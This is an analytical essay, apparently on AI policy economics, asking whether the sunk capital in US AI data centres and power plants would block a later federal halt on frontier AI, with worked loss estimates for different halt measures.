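# Data centres, energy commitments and sunk capital as obstacles to halting AI

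## The claim and the terms it needs

American companies are building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), and power plants to run them, on a very large scale, and the federal government is helping with permits, land, loans and grid rules. Some researchers and commentators think, or make claims that suggest, that this construction would make it harder for a future government to stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The argument is that owners, lenders, utilities, construction workers and county governments would all lose money, and could be expected to fight the decision whichever party made it.

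The question became more practical in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI development at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But President Trump has resisted federal oversight of the industry, and neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override his veto. A halt therefore looks more likely after January 2029, and by then companies will have had two more years to build data centres.

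### What the companies are building

An AI data centre is a group of buildings that holds racks of servers, with the power supply, cooling and cabling to keep them running. The AI chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel, are the most expensive things inside (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy staff paper). Each rack of these chips needs much more power, stronger cooling and a faster network than a rack that hosts ordinary websites.

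The chips are used both for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model for its users. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run a copy of it. Much of the hardware can do either job, so a data centre barred from training could still earn money by running existing models, provided that enough customers want them. Barnett warns that the distinction between training and inference may blur, since current "reasoning" models become more capable when inference runs for longer.

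Ownership is spread over several kinds of company. Nvidia and a few others design the chips, and mostly Asian firms such as TSMC manufacture them. The hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data-centre fleets, buy the chips and rent out computing time. Carpinelli and colleagues use a figure of 65% for the combined share of the world cloud market held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Meta runs a comparable fleet mainly for its own products. Several of the laboratories that train frontier models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own no large data centres and rent what they need. Technology companies and laboratories also lease capacity from specialist operators, under contracts that sometimes let the customer leave if the building is late, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. A ban aimed at a laboratory would therefore also affect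 the companies it rents from and their lenders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that even the richest companies now borrow to build, so lenders matter more than they did.

Supplying electricity to data centres involves another set of firms. State regulators approved three gas plants, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, that the utility Entergy will build for Hyperion, Meta's data-centre complex in rural Louisiana. Meta plans to fund seven more, which would add 5.2 gigawatts, according to The New Republic's *Bombs and Porn Are Bad Reasons to Build More Data Centers*.

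The buildout means the American data centres together with their chips, power plants and grid works. The research firm Capital Economics expects hyperscalers to spend about $800 billion in 2026, double the year before, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*. That figure includes some spending abroad and leaves out what utilities and smaller operators spend on the buildout.

### Four measures, three of them halts

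A halt is a government-imposed stop to the development of more capable AI systems. Politicians and campaigners use "pause", "ban" and "moratorium" for four different measures, one of which is not a halt by this definition.

A construction moratorium bans new data centres but lets existing ones keep training and running models. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to impose one, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on matters including federal review of AI products before release, a share of the gains for workers, and protection of household electricity bills. Companies could still train new models in existing data centres. The bill covers sites used to develop or operate AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with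 sufficiently dense racks or liquid cooling.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide prohibition of superintelligence, oppose the moratorium in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* They argue that companies would put their money into better algorithms, get more out of existing sites, or build abroad. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that may have cost $43,000 to train and whose equivalent now costs about $73, though that fall reflects cheaper computing as well as better algorithms. Koopman and Frazier take the opposite view in *The problem with pausing data centers*, writing that "Pausing data centers is pausing AI" because computing is the foundation of the technology. Both positions seem overstated. The Sanders bill forbids upgrades as well as new buildings, which on a plain reading would keep newer chips out of existing data centres.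 It also bars exports of computing hardware for AI use to countries without comparable laws, which would make building abroad harder. Such a moratorium would slow development more each year but would not stop it.

A ban on training above a compute limit acts on development directly. Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which contains such a limit. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard. Under the bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, pairs this temporary pause with a permanent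 ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Existing services would continue. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Neither chamber has passed the bill, which faced long odds in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

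A compute limit on its own becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is r, then after t years a fixed limit of L operations allows a capability that would have required L × rᵗ operations at the start. With a limit of 10²⁵, two years of progress raise that figure to 9 × 10²⁵ at the low estimate and 3.6 × 10²⁸ at the high estimate. A regulator can lower the limit as this happens, and the House bill provides for a yearly adjustment, but each reduction extends the limit to smaller computers and more owners.

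This is the case for a ban that also covers AI research. Barnett thinks some restriction on research would probably be necessary to restrain progress for more than a few months. He would restrict work that raises general capabilities and work on distributed training, which spreads one training run over many small sites. His plan, which builds on an earlier treaty proposal, combines these restrictions with a compute limit and leaves people free to run existing models. The superintelligence bill goes partway in the same direction, since Casar says it would outlaw "AI building AI", the use of AI systems to develop their successors.

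In a full shutdown, the owners switch off or disconnect their AI chips. Barnett treats this as a last resort if rival states do not trust any method of checking what the chips are doing. Each side would power down its hardware and let the other's inspectors confirm it. He expects a shutdown to cost far more than the alternatives because it would end inference as well as training, and the data centres would lose their income.

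### The argument in five premises

The lock-in argument, in its full form, needs five things to be true.

1. Federal support makes the buildout larger, earlier or harder to reverse.
2. A halt would destroy much of the buildout's value.
3. Those who would lose can turn the loss into political resistance.
4. Those whom the buildout harms do not cancel that resistance.
5. The effect outlasts the government that began it.

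All five premises can be true to different degrees, and they have different roles in the argument. Premise 1 concerns whether federal policy is responsible for the cost of a later halt. If companies would have built just as much, just as soon, without federal help, a halt would cost no less, but federal policy would not be the cause.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on the measure. A compute limit that exempts inference might leave most chips earning revenue, while a shutdown would leave none. Much of the money in a finished data centre is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can recover it, so the loss to count is the future earnings that a halt can still destroy. A stranded asset is one that loses much of its value early because policy, technology or demand has changed. Premise 2 amounts to a forecast that a halt would strand a good part of the buildout.

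Premise 3 holds only if the losers form a constituency, a group whose members gain or lose from a policy and can put pressure on politicians over it. A hyperscaler with a Washington office easily qualifies, but a pension saver with a small indirect holding in data-centre debt may never learn that he has it.

The November election may not be as strong evidence against premise 4 as it seems. People who object to higher power bills or to a construction site at the edge of town have a reason to vote against new data centres, but no obvious reason to care whether a company in another state trains a larger model in an existing building. Their opposition could win a construction moratorium while contributing little to a halt.

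Premise 5 introduces lock-in proper, the state in which past choices have made changing course much costlier than it would have been at the start. For the premise to hold, the assets, debts and contracts have to last longer than a term of office. If most of the value at risk wore out within four years and nobody renewed it, the next president would inherit little of the problem.

### Who makes the argument

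Barnett comes closest. He asks how governments that one day wanted to restrain AI might find that they no longer could, and he identifies fifteen pathways to that outcome in four groups: failures to track and monitor the hardware, erosion of the compute limit, the creation of catastrophically dangerous models, and loss of political feasibility. The buildout appears in the last group, under "societal dependence and public support". He writes that as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI, restraint would do more visible harm, and large investments, such as data centres, come to depend on continued progress. He adds that people who lose jobs to AI or suffer from its misuse may favour restraint, which casts doubt on premise 4, and that a regime that permits inference would do less harm.

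He also rates how reversible each pathway is. He considers five "almost impossible" to undo, including algorithmic progress and the training or release of a dangerous model. He rates societal dependence as "difficult" to undo. He expects AI companies to gain influence and use it to lobby against restraint, and he rates this influence as "reversible", although he marks it as worsening dependence. He bases these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. The "difficult" rating covers all forms of societal dependence, including AI companions and medical breakthroughs as well as construction, so it only loosely indicates how he would rate the buildout alone.

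Hyperscale construction may make a halt politically harder, but it also makes one easier to enforce. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. In the same paper, Barnett counts this as an advantage because inspectors can find and monitor such sites. He would even have governments discourage direct chip sales to small buyers, so that they rent from large cloud providers instead.

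Other writers make related claims with different targets. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that public support for AI infrastructure will lock the country into paying for it for years and will make the leading firms too big to fail. That covers much of premises 1 and 5, but the institute is concerned with the lasting dominance of those firms rather than with obstacles to a halt. A halt that froze the frontier but let incumbents sell their existing models might even help those firms stay dominant. The Climate and Community Institute describes a federal strategy of procurement, weak antitrust enforcement and industry influence inside government that creates a sense that AI is "too strategic to fail". In that case, resistance to a halt would come from the state's own attachment to the technology, even if nobody had lost money.

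Journalists have stated the economic version most plainly. Salon's *The double-edged sword of AI data centers* (2026) says the United States has "bet the farm on AI", so ordinary people may lose whether construction continues or slows, which is a difficulty for advocates of a moratorium. In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic had called for a slower pace, the investor Jim Morrow said in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* that people might not understand how much of the market and the economy depended on AI. These remarks support premise 2, but they do not establish that the losers would organise or that they would win.

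### Costlier, impossible, and not worth the cost

The lock-in argument is about how much harder the buildout makes a halt. Suppose that a government sees a benefit B in a halt, that the halt would do it political damage C if the buildout had never happened, and that the buildout adds D to that damage. The government acts when B exceeds C + D, so the buildout changes the decision only when B lies between C and C + D. Below that range the government would not have acted anyway, and above it the government acts despite the added damage. A president who believed that the next model might kill millions of people would probably be well above the range. One who faced divided advisers and a disputed risk might be inside it, and the buildout could then prevent a halt. D could also be negative if the buildout creates more opponents than supporters, in which case premise 4 would fail completely.

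"Impossible" applies when the government lacks the means to act, so no value of B is large enough. Barnett's clearest examples are technical: untracked chips scattered over many countries, or a dangerous model whose copies nobody can prove have been deleted. Investment in data centres does not belong with these, because its owners are known and its buildings are visible from orbit.

Whether a halt would do more good than harm depends on everyone's gains and losses, whereas C and D measure only what politicians feel. A few firms with a great deal to lose can make a halt politically difficult even if the public would gain from it on balance. A popular halt can also harm the country while posing little political risk to the politicians who order it. Barnett himself believes that the immediate losses from restraint would probably be smaller than the risks of continuing.

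Economists who agree that slowing AI would hurt the economy disagree about whether to do it. Allison Schrager of the Manhattan Institute told CBS News that the economy is "leveraged" on the idea that AI will make Americans rich, and that slowing AI means slower growth. *Data Center Moratoria Have A Lot To Recommend Them*, from the economics newsletter econjared, starts from much the same dependence but calls it a fragility. It concludes that pausing construction for six months to a year would be worthwhile despite the loss of local jobs. That conclusion is about a short construction moratorium, the mildest of the four measures, and does not apply to a halt of several years.

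## Sunk costs and the losses a halt could still cause

Economists usually reject the argument that a country has spent too much on a project to stop, because the money is gone whether or not the project continues. By this reasoning, the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have put into AI data centres should not count against a halt. That is correct for past spending, but it does not apply to the future earnings that a halt would destroy.

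### Past spending and future earnings

Unlike a sunk cost, an avoidable cost is one the owner escapes by stopping, such as next month's electricity bill. An asset's salvage value is what the owner could get by selling it or putting it to another use, and only the part of the purchase price above that value is sunk. If a company pays $100 for a machine it could resell for $40, it has sunk $60 on the day of delivery.

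Quasi-rent is what an existing asset earns above its running costs. Suppose a machine was bought for $100 and could be resold for $40. It brings in $30 a year, costs $10 a year to run and will last four years. Its quasi-rent is $20 a year, or $80 in all if we ignore interest. The owner does better to run it than to sell it, even though $80 will never repay the $100. Buying the machine was a mistake, but an order to switch it off would cost the owner another $40, because the owner would get $40 from selling it instead of $80 from running it.

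The loss from a halt is therefore the present value of the remaining quasi-rents, minus salvage value, plus any closing costs, such as cancellation fees. Present value is future income discounted for the delay in receiving it. For an unfinished asset, the loss is also reduced by the construction costs the owner no longer has to pay.

Company accounts show book value rather than lost earnings, which depend on what customers will pay from now on. Book value is the purchase price less depreciation, the part of the price that the owner has already charged against income. Depreciation follows a schedule fixed in advance, and under the straight-line method the charge is the same every year. A data centre with no customers can therefore keep a large book value until its owner writes it down.

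### A campus of one gigawatt

In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of finance at Columbia Business School, prices a 200-megawatt campus for AI training at about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for buildings, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. At the same cost per megawatt, one gigawatt would cost about $41 billion, with $28 billion (about two thirds) for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power. This is a simplification, because not every cost rises in proportion to size.

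Other estimates for a gigawatt run from $30 billion to $50 billion:

- Bloomberg's figure for a site near Abilene, Texas, is about $30 billion, of which chips and servers take $17.1 billion, according to Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026).
- The broker Bernstein expects $47 billion with Nvidia's next generation of chips, $32 billion of it for the racks, according to 許, in *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*.
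- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says $50 billion, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reports.

BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* cites an estimate of $12.9 billion for Colossus 1, Elon Musk's data centre of around 340 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. So $41 billion per gigawatt is a reasonable figure for 2026, though campuses that open later may cost more.

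Running costs are small by comparison. A cost model by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14% to its power use. On those assumptions, a gigawatt of computing equipment uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year. Bernstein's estimate is $1.3 billion, based on an electricity price nearly twice as high. Operators also pay for staff, maintenance and taxes, but most of a finished campus's revenue is quasi-rent, the amount left after running costs.

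In the rest of the example, the chips and other computing equipment last six years, the buildings and power works last twenty, the owner discounts future income at 10% a year, and nothing has any salvage value after a full shutdown. To repay its cost at that rate, the campus needs a quasi-rent of about $8.0 billion a year, $6.4 billion for the computing equipment and $1.5 billion for the rest. Epoch AI's own factors for turning capital into annual costs give a similar $8.4 billion for this campus.

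The table shows what a permanent shutdown would cost the owner, in billions of dollars. The third column is for a campus that exactly repays its cost. The last two are for campuses that earn half as much and twice as much.

| Time of the shutdown | Book value | Loss if the campus breaks even | Loss at half the earnings | Loss at twice the earnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before ground is broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.0 |
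| Mid-construction | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| After one year of operation | 35.7 | 37.1 | 18.6 | 74.3 |
| After three years | 25.1 | 28.2 | 14.1 | 56.5 |
| After six years | 9.1 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 22.5 |

If a halt comes before construction starts, the owner can still avoid the whole $41 billion cost. It loses only the profit it expected above a normal return, plus whatever it has already spent on designs, permits and land, which the table leaves out. But suppliers such as Nvidia, construction firms and electricians lose their orders even if the owner loses nothing. The table of owners' losses therefore understates how many people a halt would hurt at this stage.

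Suppose the government orders a shutdown mid-construction, when the owner has paid $6.5 billion for half the buildings and power works and no chips have arrived. Finishing would cost another $34.5 billion and produce a campus worth $41 billion, so the shutdown destroys $6.5 billion. This equals the amount already spent only because the campus was going to break even. If the market had weakened so that a finished campus would be worth $36 billion, nobody would start one. But an owner who was already halfway through the buildings would still be $1.5 billion better off finishing the campus than abandoning it, so a shutdown would destroy only that $1.5 billion. If earnings were half the break-even level, the owner would abandon the site anyway, and the government's order would cost it nothing.

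A shutdown destroys the most value once the chips are in place. The loss rises from several billion dollars to about $40 billion over the few months when the equipment arrives, then falls quickly. After six years the original chips are worthless, and the $11.2 billion still at risk is the value of the buildings and power works. They keep that value only if somebody pays for new chips, which would cost $28 billion if prices have not changed. In this respect a six-year-old campus is like a half-built one, because most of the money for its next phase has not been spent.

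Nobody knows which earnings column is right. Huang says a gigawatt can bring in about $40 billion a year, but he sells the equipment, and much of that revenue would pay for staff and research at the companies that make the AI models. If half of that revenue were quasi-rent, the loss after one year would be about $93 billion. But the assumption that the industry as a whole will break even is a demanding one. According to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, Van Nieuwerburgh calculated in September 2026 that AI revenue would have to reach about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 for investors to get the return they expect. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in around $100 billion.

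The loss also depends on when the chips earn their money. The table is based on each chip earning the same amount every year until it fails, which overstates the earnings of old chips. If a chip's earnings instead fall by 30% a year as better chips come out, the break-even campus must earn more at the start and has less left to lose later. After three years, the computing equipment would have $7.6 billion of earnings left instead of $16.0 billion, and the total loss would be $19.9 billion, below the book value of $25.1 billion. Book value could therefore overstate or understate what a halt would destroy.

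Zero salvage value is the harshest assumption in the example. Normally an owner could sell used chips to another data centre, but a national shutdown would remove most American buyers at once, and a government worried enough to order one would probably not let the chips go abroad. The site is easier to reuse. Exame reports that the price of land with available electricity in the main American markets was rising 51% a year in 2026. Data centres are behind much of that demand, so the price would fall in a shutdown, though a factory or an ordinary cloud business might still want the grid connection. If the buildings and power works sold for half their book value after three years, the owner's loss would drop from $28.2 billion to $22.7 billion.

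Some owners have passed this risk to others by contract. Meta will rent its Hyperion campus on successive four-year leases from 2029 and can leave at each renewal. If it does, the owners put the campus up for sale, and Meta must make up any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum, as Van Nieuwerburgh describes. Nvidia similarly agreed in September 2025 to buy unsold capacity from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, until early 2032 in a deal worth $6.3 billion, according to Chicago Booth. Such contracts shift losses to the guarantors without reducing the fall in value. After a national shutdown, the guarantors would face many claims at once, just as their own income fell.

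A temporary shutdown costs less. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt data centre would lose more than $5 billion. In the worked example, closing an operating campus for a year loses more, about $8 billion, assuming its chips go out of date while idle.

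### How long AI chips last

The example assumed a six-year life for chips, as Bernstein does, but some estimates are much shorter. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center investment projected to hit $32 trillion by 2050* cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that operators will replace their chips every four to six years, and a Google architect's estimate that chips last one to three. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes three years, on the grounds that data-centre chips often last no longer.

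People disagree about how long chips last partly because they mean different things by "last". A chip's physical life ends when it breaks down, but its economic life may end sooner, when its owner would do better to replace it. Nvidia and its rivals bring out a new generation every two to three years, and the gains are large. Bernstein expects a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to deliver 3.5 times the computing performance of the current Blackwell rack for about 14% more money. Where electricity is scarce, an old chip also uses power that a better one could use, so an owner may scrap equipment that still works.

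An old chip can nevertheless be worth running for years. On the electricity figures above, a break-even campus's rental income could fall by more than four fifths and still cover the power bill. As long as the site has spare power and customers will pay more than the electricity costs, the owner gains by leaving the old chips on. The shorter estimates are most plausible for chips that train frontier models, where the newest hardware matters most, and the longer ones for chips that move on to less demanding work.

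The assumed life of the computing equipment greatly affects the accounts. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year in total if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. For the campus in the example, cutting the assumed life from six years to three reduces book value after three years from $25.1 billion to $11.1 billion. The break-even loss from a shutdown at that point falls from $28.2 billion to $12.2 billion.

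Investors have reason to fear short-lived chips, but such chips weaken the lock-in argument. The sooner the equipment wears out, the less value a later government would destroy by stopping its use. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that supply shortages could make existing facilities more valuable by limiting future competition. A halt that kept new chips out of service but let existing ones run might have the same effect, and some owners would then gain from it.

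### From one campus to the whole fleet

A single campus loses value every year, but companies keep opening new ones. To see how the total changes, suppose that investment has grown at a steady rate g for a long time and has now reached I dollars a year. Equipment that a company bought s years ago cost I × e^(−gs) for each year's worth of purchases. With straight-line depreciation over L years, a fraction 1 − s/L of that cost is still on the books. Adding up all the equipment younger than L years gives the undepreciated stock:

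S = I × [1/g − (1 − e^(−gL))/(g²L)]

With no growth, the bracket becomes L/2, so a fleet of chips with a six-year life has a book value of three years' investment. The book value is 2.5 years' investment when g is 0.1 and 1.8 years' when g is 0.3, because older purchases are smaller relative to new ones when spending grows faster.

Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures in the Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). That is a growth rate of about 0.3 in the formula. The companies' forecasts for 2026 add up to $801 billion. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give slightly lower figures of $380 billion for 2025 and roughly double that for 2026. Both series include spending on things other than American AI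 data centres, so what follows shows how the total behaves and is not an estimate of what a halt would cost.

If two thirds of the $801 billion goes into computing equipment that lasts six years, one third goes into buildings and power works that last twenty, and g is 0.3, the stock at the end of 2026 is about $1.7 trillion. This is too high, because spending nearly doubled in 2026 and the formula puts 2025 spending at $593 billion instead of $416 billion, but it will do as a starting point. The table tracks the stock over time, in billions of dollars, under four assumptions about what companies do next.

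| Investment after 2026 | Computing equipment | Buildings and power | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point, end of 2026 | 955 | 742 | 1,697 |
| Stops; three years later | 303 | 609 | 912 |
| Stops; six years later | 0 | 477 | 477 |
| Halves at once; six years later | 801 | 1,158 | 1,959 |
| Stays at $801 billion a year; six years later | 1,602 | 1,839 | 3,441 |

If investment stops, depreciation removes nearly half the book value within three years and nearly three quarters within six. The value left after six years is all in buildings and power works, and the power plants that serve them can last longer still. The capital at risk from a halt therefore shrinks unless companies renew it every year, mostly by buying new chips.

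Even if companies halved their spending and held it there, the stock would be larger after six years than at the start, and it would double if they only stopped increasing their spending. Pantheon Macroeconomics thinks growth in hyperscaler spending will moderate in 2027, and a Wells Fargo strategist says most investors now agree that AI spending will slow meaningfully in 2028, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027*. But Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cites figures from Wachter and Wachter in which spending by the five largest companies still rises from $755 billion in 2026 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. The slowdown these analysts describe would leave a later government with more at stake than there is now.

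This bears on premise 5, that the effect outlasts the government that began it. If spending kept growing at 0.3, purchases in 2027 and 2028 would account for about 72% of the book value of computing equipment in January 2029. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, they would account for 64%. Most of the chips that a new president would strand have therefore not been installed yet, which makes the exposure easier to limit in advance than the word "lock-in" suggests. Companies that seriously expected a halt would probably buy less, but so far they are buying as if they don't expect one.

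### Whether people honour sunk costs anyway

The analysis so far assumes that people ignore the money already spent and consider only what a halt would destroy from now on, but voters and politicians may count both. After six years, shutting down the break-even campus would cost its owner $11.2 billion. An opponent could still say that the government was throwing away a $41 billion investment. If people respond to the larger figure, a halt would face more political opposition than the lost earnings alone would predict.

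The sunk-cost effect is psychologists' term for the tendency to continue something because of past spending on it. In one of the best-known experiments, published by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer in 1985, a university theatre gave randomly chosen season-ticket buyers a discount. Every ticket gave access to the same plays, so the price should not have affected attendance once the buyer had paid. But people who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. The difference largely disappeared in the second half.

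In another experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent most of its research budget on a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just begun selling a better one. Most people chose to spend the rest of the budget finishing the plane. When the question left out the earlier spending and asked only whether to put the same final sum into such a plane, most people refused. This comes closer to the choice a government would face, but the respondents had nothing at stake and no voters or shareholders to satisfy.

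Later tests have given mixed results. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people play a computer game in which they searched islands for treasure and paid to move between them. If sunk costs influenced the players, they would have stayed longer on islands that had cost more to reach, but the effect was small and erratic. Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro (2010) sold a water disinfectant to households in Zambia, then gave some buyers a surprise discount. They found no consistent sign that paying more made people use it more. The effect seems real in some settings, but that is not enough reason to assume it in a new one.

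People who honour sunk costs may have good reasons. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon (2010) argued that past spending can indicate, for instance, how close a project is to success, and that people who give up easily may get a reputation for it. Reputation matters for governments too. If a state licenses a data centre and then closes it without compensation, the money already spent is still sunk, but investors in any long-lived asset may ask for a higher return afterwards.

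An official may also continue a project he approved, even when he privately thinks the country would be better off stopping, because cancelling it would mean admitting that approving it was a mistake. Another motive is to avoid blame. The losses from a shutdown would be visible within days and clearly caused by whoever ordered it, whereas the harm from continuing might never come, or might come when someone else is in office.

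A change of government would weaken the pull of sunk costs without removing it, because only some of these motives depend on who is in office. A president who did not promote the buildout has no reputation to protect by defending it and can blame the waste on his predecessor. His own party may even reward him for doing so. But he would still fear blame for new losses and worry about future investors. Unlike a half-finished public project, the buildout was also funded mostly by companies. Taxpayers therefore have less reason to feel that closing a data centre wastes their money, unless they helped pay for it through subsidies or their electricity bills.

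## What different halts would leave idle

The loss figures so far are for a full shutdown. Premise 2, that a halt would destroy much of the buildout's value, could be true of a shutdown but false of milder measures that let many chips keep running.

### One campus under four measures

Take again the one-gigawatt campus with $28 billion of computing equipment and $13 billion of buildings and power works, and assume that it exactly repays its cost. The table shows how many billions of dollars the owner would lose from each measure if the government never lifted it.

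| Measure | What stops | What can still earn | Loss after three years of operation | Loss when half built |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Construction moratorium | New data centres, and upgrades under the Sanders bill | Training and inference on existing chips | 0 to 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Ban on training above a compute limit | Large training runs | Inference and small training runs | 0 to 22.6 | 0 to 6.5 |
| Compute limit with a research ban | Large training runs and research on more capable AI | Inference and training for narrow uses | 0 to 22.6 | 0 to 6.5 |
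| Full shutdown | All use of AI chips | Nothing | 28.2 | 6.5 |

A construction moratorium at first costs the owner of an operating campus nothing, and the owner may even gain because new capacity is scarce. When the chips wear out, the campus can keep running if the owner is able to replace them. The Sanders bill's ban on upgrades might prevent that, which would leave the buildings and power works idle for most of their lives. After three years of operation, the later earnings the owner would lose are worth $8.5 billion. The owner of a half-built campus loses the $6.5 billion it has spent, or only the cost of the delay if the moratorium ends after a year or two.

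Under a compute limit, the loss at an operating campus depends on how much inference customers will buy and at what price. The $22.6 billion is the worst case in a second table below, but a deeper collapse in demand would cost more. A research ban makes the higher losses more likely. Laboratories use computing for experiments as well as large training runs, so a ban leaves the owner with more capacity to refill.

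A compute limit could end much of the construction without banning it. The owner of a half-built campus could legally finish it, but that would cost another $34.5 billion, and the finished campus would be worth $41 billion only at the earnings expected before the limit. If the limit cut expected earnings by more than 16%, the owner would do better to abandon it, unless chips also became cheaper. A company that had not yet started building would drop a break-even project if expected earnings fell by any amount.

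### The agreement MIRI proposes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and other MIRI researchers, proposes both a compute limit and a research ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. No one in those states could train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the House bill. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

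For a large data centre, this limit comes close to a ban on training. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit for comparing AI hardware, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. A gigawatt campus holds the equivalent of at least half a million H100s, which would reach the limit in under an hour and a half. The owner would need more than 6,000 approvals to fill a year with permitted runs. Almost all of the campus would have to be used for inference to earn revenue.

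The agreement would also require owners to keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Moving existing clusters would inconvenience universities and smaller companies, but it might bring new tenants to the large campuses.

Scher and colleagues would let existing data centres stay open and allow new ones to be built. They would track new chips from the factory so that none escape monitoring, and they would exempt safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because tamper-resistant devices that could tell training from inference are still under development.

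Barnett's plan, which builds on this one, exempts inference only because today's models are not "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. If such a model already existed, Barnett thinks governments would have to monitor inference too. They could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Because a few chips can run a copy of a frontier model, they would have to check small clusters too, which he warns may be prohibitively difficult.

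The exemption that protects data-centre owners may therefore be temporary. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's new model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if given the right tools and access. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release the model. People could reasonably disagree about whether Astra meets Barnett's definition, but more capable models will make it harder to exempt inference from a halt. A halt in 2029 could then cost the owner of a given data centre more than the same halt in 2026, even if nobody had built anything in between.

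### Whether inference would fill the capacity

An exemption for inference helps owners only if customers buy the computing time that training used to take. Let R be the campus's yearly rental income before the halt and c its yearly running cost. Let u be the share of its capacity that it can still sell, and p the new rental price as a fraction of the old one. If idle chips use no power, the yearly quasi-rent after the halt is

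Q = u × (p × R − c)

For the break-even campus, R is about $8.6 billion and c, counting only electricity, is about $0.6 billion. The table gives the formula's results for a campus that has operated for three years, with losses in billions of dollars. In the last column, the price of new chips falls in proportion to the rental price.

| Capacity still in use | Rental price | Loss if new chips cost the same | Loss if new chips get cheaper |
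|---|---|---:|---:|
| All | Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| All | 20% lower | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| All | 40% lower | 17.0 | 13.2 |
| Half | Unchanged | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Half | 40% lower | 22.6 | 20.7 |

If prices fell by only 20%, the campus would earn about $6.2 billion a year above its running costs. That is enough to keep the present chips on, but a new set would need to earn $6.4 billion a year to cover its purchase price. The owner would therefore run the old chips until they wore out and then leave the buildings empty. Chipmakers that had lost orders would probably cut their prices before that happened, so the likely loss lies between the figures in the two columns.

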